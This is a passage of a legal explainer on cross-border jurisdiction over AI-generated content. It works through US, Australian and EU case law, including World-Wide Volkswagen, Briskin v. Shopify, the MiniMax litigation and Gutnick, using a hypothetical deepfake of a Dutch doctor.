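# Which countries' rules apply when AI-generated content crosses borders

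## How an AI output travels, and the three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, property and events, including the power to make laws, hear disputes in court and compel obedience. It mostly stops at the national border. Online material has strained this arrangement for three decades, because a page uploaded in one country opens in almost every other. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound or video on request, add more people and countries. A company in one country builds the system, someone in a second types the request, and the result may cause harm in a third.

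No general treaty decides whose rules apply when AI output crosses a border. *International jurisdiction law*, by Cedric Ryngaert, describes a body of custom that states have built up by claiming jurisdiction and occasionally objecting to each other's claims. Each country adds its own statutes and case law. Much of this law developed to deal with crimes and price-fixing cartels, and courts later extended it to websites.

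### How an output travels

An output is whatever an AI system produces: text, images, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Outputs can reach other countries before the system itself does. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, opened its video generator Seedance 2.0 to users in China in early 2026 and planned a worldwide launch for mid-March. Before that launch, clips made with the tool, including a fistfight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, quickly circulated on X, the American social network, according to heise's *Copyright trouble*. Viewers watched some of the clips millions of times, according to The Standard's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims*.

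The Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, promptly sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter in February. According to heise, which cited sources of the news site The Information, ByteDance postponed the foreign launch. In August the two sides signed an agreement on copyright safeguards (Business Standard, *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group*, 2026). Because the agreement was private, it did not settle whether American law could have applied to a tool offered only in China.

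The clips left China through redistribution, which is the copying, reposting or reuse of an output by someone other than the company whose system produced it.

### The false video of a Dutch doctor

In a similar hypothetical case, a US company offers a video tool in Brazil but geo-blocks it in the Netherlands, refusing access to anyone whose estimated location is there. A user in Brazil asks for a video of a real Dutch doctor confessing to fraud, and the tool makes one, though the doctor never confessed to anything. A stranger reposts the video on a social media platform unconnected to the tool, and people in the Netherlands and India watch it.

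Radboudumc, a Dutch university hospital, warned in its notice *Increase in deepfakes also affects healthcare providers* that fake videos now affect healthcare staff and that it is difficult to intercept them all. It asked the public to report any they come across.

| Role | In the example | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | the company that built the tool and offers it | United States |
| Deployer | perhaps nobody | |
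| User who prompts | the person who asked for the video | Brazil |
| Person who reposts | the stranger | unknown |
| Platform | the network that carries the repost | unknown |
| Person harmed | the doctor | Netherlands |

The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online, defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, free or for payment. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A Brazilian user with a private grudge is therefore not a deployer, but a marketing agency that made the same video for a rival clinic would be.

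Real chains often have more steps. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that someone can easily move a general-purpose model from one country to another, though the legality of training or using it may differ between the two. The paper's example is a person who independently fine-tunes (trains further, for a narrower purpose) a model whose original training probably broke EU data protection law. It is unclear how EU regulators should treat that person. The problem was rarer with single-task systems, because a company typically developed them on its own data within one jurisdiction.

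### What differs from a website

Courts developed their tests for online jurisdiction in cases about websites. They asked whether a defendant had directed its activity at a place (targeting), or could reasonably have expected effects or a lawsuit there (foreseeability). Both tests depend on a choice the defendant made. On an ordinary website that choice is fairly easy to find, because one party usually writes or selects the content, publishes it and decides whom to sell to.

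In the case of the doctor's video, different people made the choices. The US company chose Brazil as a market, but it didn't write the confession or pick the doctor. Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "infers" from the input it receives how to generate its outputs. The definition is also meant to be usable outside the EU. *Recital 12*, which explains it, calls for close alignment with the work of international organisations on AI.

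A provider has some control, though more over kinds of request than over individual videos, and that control is imprecise. When ByteDance added filters to Seedance in China, paying users complained that the tool refused prompts unrelated to copyrighted material.

The user, by contrast, picks the doctor and the crime but has no say in how the company trained the model, which requests it refuses or whether it marks its videos as artificial. Once the output has left the service and is on another company's platform, geo-blocking the tool for Dutch users has no effect on it.

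Some of this differs from earlier media only in degree. People photocopied newspapers long before they reposted videos, and social networks have always carried material they did not write. A newer feature is that the provider's own system made the content. The provider's lawyers will compare the tool to a camera, whose maker nobody sues over a photograph. The doctor's lawyers will answer that a camera needs something in front of it, whereas the company's model supplied the face, the voice and the confession.

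### Three powers

Lawyers split jurisdiction into three powers because different limits apply to each. The usual definitions come from the Restatement (Fourth), a 2018 summary of American foreign relations law by the American Law Institute, which Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, examines in detail:

- The power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) is a state's authority to make law that applies to given people, property or conduct.
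- The power to hear a case (adjudicative jurisdiction, or in the United States personal jurisdiction where the question is authority over a defendant) is its authority to apply law to people or things, mainly through its courts.
- The power to enforce (enforcement jurisdiction) is its authority to compel compliance.

A state may have one of these kinds of jurisdiction without the others. Dutch courts, for instance, heard a claim against Shell over oil spills in Nigeria. They had power over the company because it was based in the Netherlands, but in 2021 the Hague Court of Appeal decided liability under Nigerian law rather than Dutch law.

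A court can also take a case before deciding which country's rules apply. In 2025 an Ontario court let newspaper publishers proceed with claims against six companies in the OpenAI group, the American maker of ChatGPT. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman stresses that the court did not settle whether Canada's Copyright Act covers the alleged conduct.

The power to enforce has the firmest limit. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without that state's consent or some other rule that permits it, so Dutch police cannot search a flat in Brazil even if Dutch law clearly forbids the video. A law that reaches people abroad may therefore have no effect without foreign cooperation. Ryngaert sees the limit coming under pressure online, where a growing number of Western states order internet companies to hand over data they store abroad. Whether international law allows such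 orders remains unsettled.

A country may also be involved only in enforcement. An American court may enforce a foreign judgment against a US company even though American rules played no part in the decision. It may also refuse, and courts tend to do so when the foreign court had only a weak basis for taking the case. A Dutch doctor who wins in a Dutch court may therefore have to argue about jurisdiction again in a foreign court.

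Lawyers disagree about whether international law limits the power to hear civil cases. The Restatement (Fourth) says that it generally does not, apart from immunities such as those of foreign states, and that the limits come from each country's own law. American courts, for example, require sufficient contacts between the defendant and the United States, while in EU countries people can generally be sued where they live. Ryngaert thinks the Restatement goes too far, since a court that hears a dispute with no genuine connection to its country may intrude on another state just as a legislature can.

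### Grounds for making rules

The classic case on the power to make rules arose after the French steamer Lotus struck a Turkish ship, killing eight Turkish people, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, found no rule that forbade the prosecution. It added that states have "a wide measure of discretion" in applying their laws to acts abroad.

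States no longer behave as if that were so. They usually give a legal basis when they pass laws that apply to foreigners abroad, and other states object when the basis looks weak. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), by a group of Chinese and European lawyers, concludes from this practice that a state needs a link to whatever it wants to regulate. The Restatement (Fourth) calls this a "genuine connection". Three kinds matter most for AI outputs.

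Territory is the oldest basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate conduct that begins or ends on its soil. Van Benthem and colleagues find that states increasingly prefer to base jurisdiction on where online conduct ends. Its starting point is hard to pin down when a cloud service splits processing between several countries, and a company can move its servers to wherever the law suits it.

Scholars disagree about how much has to happen in the receiving country for it to have jurisdiction. Van Benthem and colleagues list the mere accessibility of a website among the results that can tie conduct to a territory. Ryngaert argues that applying local criminal law to the person who uploaded the content is problematic if nobody aimed it at local users, because no one can know every criminal law in the world. This objection is stronger for the US company than for the user, who at least knew that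 the doctor was Dutch.

A second ground is the effect within a state's territory of conduct that takes place wholly abroad. The idea developed in competition law, where a country may tolerate a cartel among its exporters because it brings in money, while the country that buys the goods pays higher prices and wants to act. The Restatement (Fourth) requires a "substantial effect" (the section is reprinted by the online casebook library H2O). Its 1987 predecessor, the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, also covered conduct that was intended to have such an effect but did not. Nobody has fixed how large an effect must be, and van Benthem and colleagues worry that online nearly everything can be said to affect everything else. Some lawyers reject this ground outside economic law.

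Nationality is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what its own citizens do abroad, and states apply the same principle to companies incorporated at home. The United States could therefore make rules for what the company's tool does in Brazil.

The victim's nationality is a far weaker basis for jurisdiction. States use it mainly for terrorism and other serious crimes, and seldom outside criminal law, so the doctor's Dutch passport would not by itself give the Netherlands a strong claim. Under international law, states may also claim jurisdiction over threats to their security and over a few crimes, such as genocide, that any state may punish.

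None of these grounds outranks the others, and several states can have valid grounds at the same time. American courts have sometimes weighed the interests of the states involved, mostly in antitrust cases. Ryngaert once hoped this weighing would become a rule of international law, but finds too little state practice to call it one.

### What the doctor's video leaves open

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper about building AI systems that follow the law, names several places whose law might govern a system. It could be the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is, or where the people it affects are. For the doctor's video that points to Brazil, the United States and the Netherlands, plus wherever the servers happen to stand. India comes in only because people there watched. The questions are then fairly concrete:

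- Do Dutch or EU rules reach a provider that kept Dutch users out of its tool?
- Can the doctor sue the Brazilian user in a Dutch court, when it was a stranger who put the video in front of Dutch viewers?
- Is it enough for India that people there saw the video, if none of them had heard of the doctor?
- Does the stranger answer for the video wherever people watch it, or only where the stranger lives?
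- If a Dutch court orders the platform to take the video down, must it disappear in India and Brazil as well?
- If the provider, the user or the platform ignores a Dutch ruling, who can make them obey?

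## United States: from a car in Oklahoma to Briskin v. Shopify

Americans often sue one another across state lines, so their courts had to decide long before the internet when a court in one state may hear a case against someone from another. The constitutional limit comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court has taken this to mean that a state court can bind a defendant to a judgment only if the defendant has "minimum contacts" with the state.

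A company can be sued on any claim in its home states, which are ordinarily the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its head office. This is called general jurisdiction. The Dutch doctor in the false video could sue the American video company there, even if it had geo-blocked the Netherlands. Courts in other states have only specific jurisdiction, which means the claim must arise from or relate to something the company did in that state or directed at it. The harder cases arise when injured people sue where the injury happened.

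### The Robinsons' Audi

Harry and Kay Robinson bought an Audi in Massena, New York, in 1976. The next year, they were driving through Oklahoma to a new home in Arizona when another car hit theirs from behind. The Audi caught fire, and Kay Robinson and her two children were severely burned. The family blamed the design of the fuel system and sued the manufacturer, the importer, the regional distributor (World-Wide Volkswagen) and the dealer in Oklahoma. Only the distributor and the dealer took their objections to being sued there to the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided *World-Wide Volkswagen Corp. v. Woodson* in 1980.

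Neither company sold, serviced or advertised cars in Oklahoma. The distributor's territory was New York, New Jersey and Connecticut. The Robinsons argued that cars travel, so anyone who sells one can foresee an accident in another state. Six of the nine justices rejected this argument because it would allow sellers to be sued wherever their products went. A tyre shop in California, for example, might have to defend itself in Pennsylvania after a blowout there. Instead, the defendant's own dealings with the state must make it foreseeable that it would be sued there. A customer's unilateral act, such as driving the car to Oklahoma, does not count as the seller's contact with the state.

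The justices still allowed a state's courts to hear lawsuits against a company that sends goods into the "stream of commerce" expecting consumers in that state to buy them. Audi and its importer, which sold cars across the country, remained defendants in the Oklahoma case.

This is the older American case closest to redistribution. A customer took a finished product out of the sellers' market, and the harm happened where the sellers did no business. An AI provider can make the dealer's argument when someone reposts a clip and it causes harm in a place where the provider does no business. Arguing that AI videos are bound to spread will not help the plaintiff, because the Robinsons made the same argument about cars and lost.

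The car analogy is imperfect because a car can be in only one state at a time, whereas a popular clip reaches all fifty at once. That difference helps the provider, which would have to answer in every state if the clip's travels created jurisdiction. The doctor can argue that the Robinsons chose the car and drove it to Oklahoma themselves, while the doctor had nothing to do with the tool or the repost. But the rule exists to protect defendants from distant courts, and a plaintiff's innocence doesn't create a contact between the defendant and the state. The doctor has a better argument about scale. The rule spared a small-town dealer and a distributor that served three states, but a provider that offers its tool nationwide looks much more like Audi, except in states it has really stayed out of.

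### Calder and the effects test

Four years later, in *Calder v. Jones* (1984), all nine justices found that California courts had jurisdiction over two men who had worked from another state on a story about a Californian. The *National Enquirer*, a tabloid based in Florida, had reported that the actress Shirley Jones drank so heavily that she could not work. Jones lived in California and sued there, naming the reporter and the editor, Iain Calder, as well as the paper. The Court relied on the story's links to California. The story was about Jones's work there and drew on Californian sources, and the paper sold about 600,000 copies a week in the state, more than in any other. The two men also knew that Jones would suffer most of the harm there.

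Lower courts turned this into the "effects test". The plaintiff must show that the defendant acted intentionally, expressly aimed the act at the state, and caused harm that the defendant knew the plaintiff was likely to suffer there. Courts apply the same test to foreign defendants, but ask whether the act was aimed at the country as a whole. Orrick's *Personal Jurisdiction/Forum Non Conveniens* (2019) reports a case in which an American court relied partly on this test to keep non-US defendants in the case.

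Most disputes are over express aiming, because an intentional act and knowledge of the likely harm are fairly easy to show against anyone who publishes something disparaging about a person and knows where that person lives.

### Early websites

Early internet cases tried another test. In a 1997 case, the Pennsylvania lighter manufacturer Zippo sued Zippo Dot Com, a Californian internet news service, in federal court in Pennsylvania. The judge placed websites on a sliding scale, from those through which a company plainly did business with people in the state to passive sites that only displayed information. For sites in between, jurisdiction depended on how interactive and commercial they were. The news service had about 3,000 paying subscribers in Pennsylvania, so the judge readily found that the court could hear the case.

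Courts used the scale widely for some years and then lost confidence in it, mainly because the web changed and almost every site now lets visitors log in, type or buy something. The scale also measured the wrong thing, since a site can be highly interactive and have nothing to do with Pennsylvania. A chatbot would rank near the top of the scale in every state at once, so the scale can't help a judge decide whether it has ties to a particular state.

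In *Illinois v. Hemi Group* (2010), the federal appeals court in Chicago analyzed jurisdiction without using the *Zippo* sliding scale. The defendant, an online cigarette seller in New Mexico, shipped to every state except New York. The court counted that exception against the company because it showed that the company knew selling to a state's residents could expose it to lawsuits there, yet kept selling in the other states. Geo-blocking therefore helps a provider avoid jurisdiction in the places it blocks, but may strengthen the case for jurisdiction in the places it still serves.

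In *Young v. New Haven Advocate* (2002), jurisdiction depended on which readers the publisher meant to reach. Connecticut had sent some of its prisoners to a prison in Virginia, and two Connecticut newspapers ran critical articles in print and online. The prison's warden, Stanley Young, sued them in Virginia, saying the articles portrayed him as a racist who encouraged abuse. Although the articles were about a Virginian's work in Virginia and anyone there could read them, the federal appeals court for the region ruled that courts in Virginia had no jurisdiction over the case. The newspapers had written for Connecticut readers about a Connecticut policy, and nothing showed that they meant to reach a Virginia audience.

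The fact that content is accessible in a state is therefore not enough to give its courts jurisdiction, even when the victim obviously lives there. Generative AI makes the intended audience harder to identify, because the provider has no particular viewers in mind when the system makes a video, and the user may never have meant it to go beyond a few friends.

### Walden and Ford

In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) the Supreme Court tightened the aiming requirement. A police officer working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration had seized about $97,000 in cash at Atlanta airport from two gamblers traveling home to Nevada from Puerto Rico (American Bar Association webinar slides, 2022). The gamblers sued in Nevada, alleging that the officer later drafted a false statement to help the government keep the money. All nine justices rejected jurisdiction because the officer had acted only in Georgia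 and the gamblers would have been without their money wherever they were.

The plaintiff cannot be the only link between the defendant and the state, and the contact has to be with the state itself rather than with someone who lives there. In a footnote, the justices did not decide how this applies to "virtual" contacts. The question is still open, as Meta (2026) complained in a brief to them twelve years later.

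*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) helped plaintiffs. Markkaya Gullett died near her home in Montana when a tyre on her Ford Explorer failed. Ford had first sold the car in Washington State, and later resales brought it to Montana. Ford argued that nothing it did in Montana had caused the accident. The Supreme Court ruled against Ford. A claim must "arise out of or relate to" the defendant's contacts with the state, and the Court held that "relate to" covers some links that are not causal. Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana, so it could be sued there over one that arrived second-hand.

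If a provider sells its video tool in Montana and a clip defames someone there, Montana courts may have jurisdiction over the provider even if the clip came from a user in Oregon. Under Ford's reasoning, a third party's unilateral act protects a company from jurisdiction only where the company does not serve the market for that kind of product. This is an argument by analogy, since the justices expressly declined to consider internet transactions.

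### Briskin's phone

In June 2019, Brandon Briskin used his iPhone in California to buy athletic wear from a Californian brand called IABMFG. The checkout form carried the brand's name but came from Shopify, a Canadian company that runs the technical side of merchants' online shops. When Briskin first looked at one of the items, Shopify put cookies (small tracking files) on his phone, and when he pressed "Pay now" his details went to Shopify. Only someone with technical knowledge and special software could have noticed this. The account comes from *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), a ruling of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

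Briskin alleged that the cookies tracked him across Shopify's network of merchants and recorded his location, and that Shopify turned the data into consumer profiles, which it sold. He sued in California on behalf of himself and others in the same position. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and three appeal judges agreed. In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit, rehearing the case en banc with eleven judges, reversed the dismissal. Ten of the eleven thought a court in California could hear the case, though not all for the same reasons.

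Judge Wardlaw's majority opinion concluded that Shopify had deliberately targeted Briskin in California, because Shopify conceded that its geolocation technology allowed it to know the phone was there when it installed the cookies, and because the complaint alleged that Shopify then used the data to build and sell profiles without his knowledge or consent.

Shopify's main defence was that it ran the same service everywhere and was indifferent to where its buyers were. Earlier Ninth Circuit cases supported this argument because they required "differential targeting", meaning the defendant had to treat the state differently from other places. The majority dropped the requirement, reasoning that a company reaching into all fifty states would otherwise escape the courts of nearly all of them. According to *Ninth Circuit Expands Specific Jurisdiction for E-Commerce Platforms*, a commentary by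 the law firm Clark Hill, the majority noted that the Supreme Court had already rejected the idea that a nationwide company is "jurisdictionally nowhere" outside its home states.

*Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (Goldman, 2025) lists the precedents that *Briskin* overruled. One of them, *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat*, matters more for AI than Shopify's cookies do. The defendant, a Polish man, helped run a pornography site where users posted the videos. About a fifth of the visitors were American, and the site showed advertisements based on the viewer's location. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit held that he had not aimed the site at the United States. Until April 2025, a foreign company whose users supply the unlawful material could have relied on that decision.

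Two judges agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. Judge Collins thought it was enough for jurisdiction that each Shopify company had allegedly committed, or was responsible for, a wrong in California. Judge Bumatay preferred an analogy to physical presence, which would make targeting unnecessary.

Judge Callahan dissented, calling the outcome a "traveling cookie" rule. Once a company has put a cookie on someone's device, Callahan wrote, "jurisdiction attaches wherever that person happens to be", including wherever they travel later. The law firm Vedder Price agreed in *Opening Door to Universal Jurisdiction in Internet Cases*, calling the majority's view "alarmingly expansive". The majority's partial answer is that it relied on what Shopify could know when the cookies were installed. But Briskin also alleged that the cookies kept reporting the phone's location, so Shopify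 would also know about a trip to Nevada. It's hard to see what would limit the majority's reasoning.

*Walden* is less of an obstacle than the dissent suggests. The officer in that case acted only in Georgia, whereas Shopify itself made contact with California by running its software on a phone there. It is less clear how far this reasoning extends beyond secret tracking.

Thirty states and the District of Columbia supported Briskin, saying they had to be able to enforce their consumer laws against companies that enter their markets online, according to the Insurance Journal (2025). The US Chamber of Commerce warned of harm to back-end service providers whose software people use worldwide, a description that fits many AI companies. The law firm Dechert (2025) told its clients that within a month of the ruling, federal courts were already acknowledging how broad it looked.

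### Instagram and Clearview in Vermont

Two Vermont cases from later in 2025 show how far a state court's jurisdiction over online companies now extends. Vermont sued Meta over the design of Instagram, and Meta replied that it had not aimed the app at Vermont. The Vermont Supreme Court rejected this argument in August. More than 29,000 teenagers in the state used Instagram daily under contracts that let Meta collect their data. Meta had also studied Vermont teenagers to hold their attention and sell more advertising to Vermont businesses. It made no difference that Instagram was equally available everywhere else. Valley News (2026) reported in June that Meta had tried and failed to take the case to the US Supreme Court.

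Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the open internet and sells a search service that matches a new photograph to a person. Vermont argued that its database included residents who had never consented. In December 2025 a trial judge, Daniel Richardson, dismissed the case. According to the Vermont Superior Court's *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc* (2025), Clearview had no customers in Vermont and no dealings with the people in its database. The state pointed to a free trial Clearview had once offered to a local bank, a federal agency with a licence and an office in Vermont, and Clearview's entry in the state's register of data brokers. Richardson found that none of these amounted to a real contact with Vermont, separately or together with the database. Relying on *Walden*, he found that holding data about people who live in Vermont did not show that Clearview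 had reached into the state. A federal court in New Jersey had dismissed a case against Clearview for lack of jurisdiction a few months earlier, and Richardson found its reasoning persuasive.

VTDigger reported that Vermont's attorney general described the ruling as "a call to the Legislature". But the Legislature can't do much about this obstacle, because Vermont's statute already extends the jurisdiction of the state's courts as far as the Constitution allows.

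The ruling suggests that an AI provider cannot be sued in Vermont merely because its model was trained on a Vermonter's photographs. Data companies that sell into a state are more exposed to suit there. In March 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey found that seven of eight such companies had purposefully entered the state's market, according to Law360's *ATLAS DATA PRIVACY CORPORATION v. PUBLICNSA, LLC et al* (2026).

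### What a logged location proves

An online service can usually estimate a user's location from their internet address, and a provider that geo-blocks some countries has to do so. It therefore knows, at least roughly, where each user it admits is. Under *Briskin*, that knowledge helps to show that the provider aimed its conduct at the user's state when it also wrongs that user, such as by secretly selling what they typed. A provider could stop estimating locations, but it would then be unable to geo-block, which is its best defence under *World-Wide Volkswagen*.

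The log is much less useful to the victim of an output, because it records where the user was. If the user and victim live in the same state, the provider knowingly served someone there and the harm happened there, so the victim can combine *Briskin* with *Ford*. If the user was in Brazil, the log shows only that the provider served someone in Brazil.

A prompt may reveal more than the log does, because someone who types the doctor's name and hospital has told the system where the harm will fall. Calder and his reporter knew where the harm to Jones would fall, but they had worked on the article themselves, while a provider's staff will probably never have read the prompt. It's uncertain whether a court would treat information that passed through the company's computers as something the company knew. The answer would matter a good deal to the doctor, since nearly every request for a fake video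 of a real person has to identify that person.

*Briskin* binds federal courts only in the western states. Judges elsewhere can still require evidence that a company gave their state special attention, and plaintiffs continue to look for it. When Dow Jones sued the American AI search company Perplexity in New York, the publishers cited its local hiring, a page inviting users to discover New York, and marketing that showed Perplexity in Times Square, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). The judge refused to dismiss the case.

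### Foreign AI companies

Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lawyers sometimes call the national long-arm statute, can apply to a foreign company that has few contacts with any single state but many with the country as a whole. It lets a court count contacts with the entire United States when the claim arises under federal law and no state's courts could hear the case against the defendant.

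Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. used this route against MiniMax, the Chinese operation behind the video generator Hailuo AI. They sued a Shanghai company and a Singapore company for copyright infringement, a federal claim. In May 2026 Judge Blumenfeld of a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the judge found an application to register the MINIMAX trademark in the United States sufficient for jurisdiction at this stage. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) attributes the trademark filings to the Shanghai company.

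The studios had also complained that Hailuo advertised itself with their characters on Instagram and paid Instagram users to promote it. According to Loeb & Loeb, that evidence counted toward liability, while the trademark application established jurisdiction. The studios' lawyers had generated the sample clips, so the judge didn't need to decide whether videos reposted by strangers can create a jurisdictional contact.

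Clearview had also filed with a government, but its registration as a data broker did not help establish jurisdiction in Vermont. The difference seems to be that Clearview registered because it believed the law required it, whereas a company chooses to apply for an American trademark because it wants American law to protect its name. In 1980 the Supreme Court had noted that the car sellers received no such benefit from Oklahoma's law. A foreign provider can avoid this kind of contact by not applying for a trademark.

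Ordinary sales remain a safer basis for jurisdiction. In 2024 the federal appeals court in New York upheld jurisdiction over a Chinese shopping site accused of selling counterfeit dolls (Snell & Wilmer, *Second Circuit Clarifies Showing Necessary to Satisfy New York's Long-Arm Statute*, 2024). The site had accepted orders and payment from New Yorkers and later cancelled the orders, and the judges did not require proof that any doll had arrived. A foreign provider that sells subscriptions to people in New York would be in a similar position, at least for claims connected with those subscriptions.

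Victims of "nudifiers", tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, have struggled to deliver court papers to the operators, a step that comes before any argument about whether the operators aimed their conduct at the state. A 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the operators of ClothOff, which she says a classmate used on a photograph of her at the beach. The user and the victim were apparently both in New Jersey, so this should be one of the easier cases for showing a contact with the state. But her complaint names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Belarus, and according to Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, the biggest obstacle is likely to be delivering the papers to them.

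San Francisco's city attorney has a separate case against the operators of similar sites. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the office had served eight defendants, settled with two, and expected default judgments against at least three companies. Courts enter default judgments when defendants don't appear, so these will add little to the law on contacts. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) credits certain domain registrars and registries, the businesses that manage web addresses, with helping to take sites down.

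### What *Fuld* changes

All the limits described so far come from the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. The Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, also guarantees due process, and for decades many federal courts assumed that the two amendments set the same limits. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* that they do not.

American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank sued the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority under federal antiterrorism law. Courts dismissed such claims for lack of sufficient contacts with the United States. In 2019 Congress passed a statute that treats certain payments connected with attacks on Americans, or certain activities in the United States, as consent to jurisdiction. The Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that limits on state courts exist partly to stop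 one state from intruding on another, a concern that doesn't apply to Congress, which also has power over foreign affairs. The Court declined to say how far Congress could go, because this statute covered a narrow group of defendants and tied jurisdiction to conduct that involved the United States.

For AI, this is mostly a possibility. Congress could now try to make foreign providers answer in federal court for, say, sexual deepfakes of Americans, even if the provider had not targeted any state. A court would still have to decide whether such a law was fair, and the law would lack the counterterrorism interest that supported the statute in *Fuld*. The decision does not help Vermont against Clearview, or anyone bringing an ordinary defamation claim under state law in a state court. Eleven months after the decision, the judge in the MiniMax case was still looking for minimum contacts with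 the United States as a whole.

### The doctor's video under American tests

The American tests could matter even if the doctor sues in the Netherlands. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal statute, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign court's jurisdiction met American due-process standards. If the doctor won damages at home and tried to collect them in the United States, a judge there would have to test the Dutch court's jurisdiction roughly as they would test an Oklahoma court's.

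The doctor would probably lose against the provider. The company blocked Dutch users, and the video reached the Netherlands through a user and a stranger. *Ford* doesn't help because the company served no Dutch market for the tool, and *Briskin* doesn't help because the only location the company logged was in Brazil. The prompt is the doctor's best chance, if a judge accepts that the company knew what it contained. The result would change if the geo-block were a sham, or if the company sold the same tool to Dutch customers through a partner.

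The Brazilian user is more exposed. The user knew that the doctor was Dutch, and made up a crime and attributed it to a real person, which resembles what happened to Shirley Jones. But the *Enquirer* itself sold 600,000 copies a week in California, whereas a stranger brought the clip to Dutch viewers. If the user sent the clip only to friends in Brazil, *Young* and *Walden* both favour the user. If the user had sent it to the doctor's hospital, the doctor would have a good case for express aiming.

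Whether a country has jurisdiction over the stranger depends on the repost. A Dutch caption or a tag naming the hospital would be good evidence that the stranger aimed it at a particular country, while a bare repost to followers around the world would be weak evidence. India could not claim jurisdiction over the stranger just because people there watched.

The platform would have the weakest objection to jurisdiction. If it has Dutch account holders and sells advertising to reach them, it is in the same position as Meta in Vermont, and a court could hear the case against it. The doctor would still have to show that the platform was liable for a video it neither made nor chose.

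## Australia, Canada and the EU: where content is read, and whom it is aimed at

American judges ask whether the defendant directed some action at the state where the lawsuit was filed. Courts in Australia, Canada and the European Union have more often started from where the reader or the victim is, at least in cases about reputation. In disputes over sales and some kinds of intellectual property, European judges come closer to the American approach and ask whom the defendant was trying to reach. The answer can affect both whether a court may hear the case and which country's law it applies.

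### Gutnick and the place of download

In October 2000 the American financial weekly *Barron's* ran an article about Joseph Gutnick, a businessman who lived in the Australian state of Victoria. Gutnick said it made him out to be a tax evader and money launderer, and he sued the publisher, Dow Jones, in Victoria. According to PBS (2002), Dow Jones said the printed magazine had 14 subscribers in Australia, five of them in Victoria. The website had about 550,000 subscribers, about 1,700 of whom paid with credit cards that had Australian addresses, according to the High Court of Australia's *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002).

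Dow Jones kept the site on servers in New Jersey and argued that it had published the article there, so New Jersey law should govern the dispute and Victoria was the wrong place to hear it. All seven judges rejected the appeal. In the main opinion, four of them said that publication requires both a publisher to make material available and someone else to take it in. An article harms a reputation only when someone reads it, and people have to download a web page to read it. Defamation therefore ordinarily happens where the download happens, provided the victim has a reputation there. Australian courts apply the law of the place where a wrong occurred, so Gutnick could sue in Victoria under Victorian law.

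The judges also thought the New Jersey rule would be less certain than it sounded. Dow Jones had proposed an exception for servers in an "adventitious or opportunistic" place, and the judges wondered whether that covered a company that chose a country for its low costs or kept servers in two countries as a precaution. Justice Callinan added that publishers would move their servers to wherever the law favoured them.

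Dow Jones's best point was about the alternative. If the place of download decides, a publisher has to consider the law of every country on earth, because it can't stop people anywhere from opening its pages. The main opinion has three replies:

- A victim can win substantial damages only in a place where the victim has a reputation.
- People seldom bother to sue abroad unless the judgment will be worth something, which often depends on whether they can enforce it where the publisher has assets.
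- In all but the most unusual cases, a publisher that knows whom an article is about also knows which country's defamation law that person is likely to use.

The third reply is strongest for a newspaper and weakest for an AI provider. An editor at *Barron's* knew the article was about Gutnick and could find out where he lived, but perhaps nobody at the video company knew about the doctor. The Brazilian user and the stranger are in much the same position as the editor, since each decided to spread a claim about a recognisable person.

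If people in India watched the video but none had heard of the doctor, the doctor had no reputation there to damage, and Justice Callinan expected at most nominal damages in such cases. Damages could be larger if the doctor were known in India, for example from training surgeons in Mumbai.

Justice Kirby agreed with the result but called it less than "wholly satisfactory". He thought the cost of suing a foreign publisher would deter most people, and that a publisher with no assets in the country might ignore the case. He wanted national legislation and international discussion, and thought courts could not solve the problem alone.

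One passage of the main opinion, though not about the internet, could matter a good deal for AI. The judges said that when a claim depends on the quality of the defendant's conduct, as in negligence, the place where the defendant acted is usually very important. If the doctor sued the company for defamation, an Australian court would look to the place where people watched the video. If the doctor instead sued it for carelessly releasing a tool without safeguards, the same court might look to the United States, where the company built the tool, so the choice of claim could decide whose law applies to the same video.

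Reposting fits the Australian approach well. Under the common-law rule that the judges kept, each communication of a defamatory statement is a separate wrong, so the stranger commits one by reposting the video. Courts in common-law countries can also hold the first publisher liable for a repetition that was the natural and probable result of the original publication. The doctor would therefore have a stronger argument against a user who made the clip and posted it publicly, where it could be expected to spread, than against one who sent it to two friends.

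### Bangoura's move to Ontario

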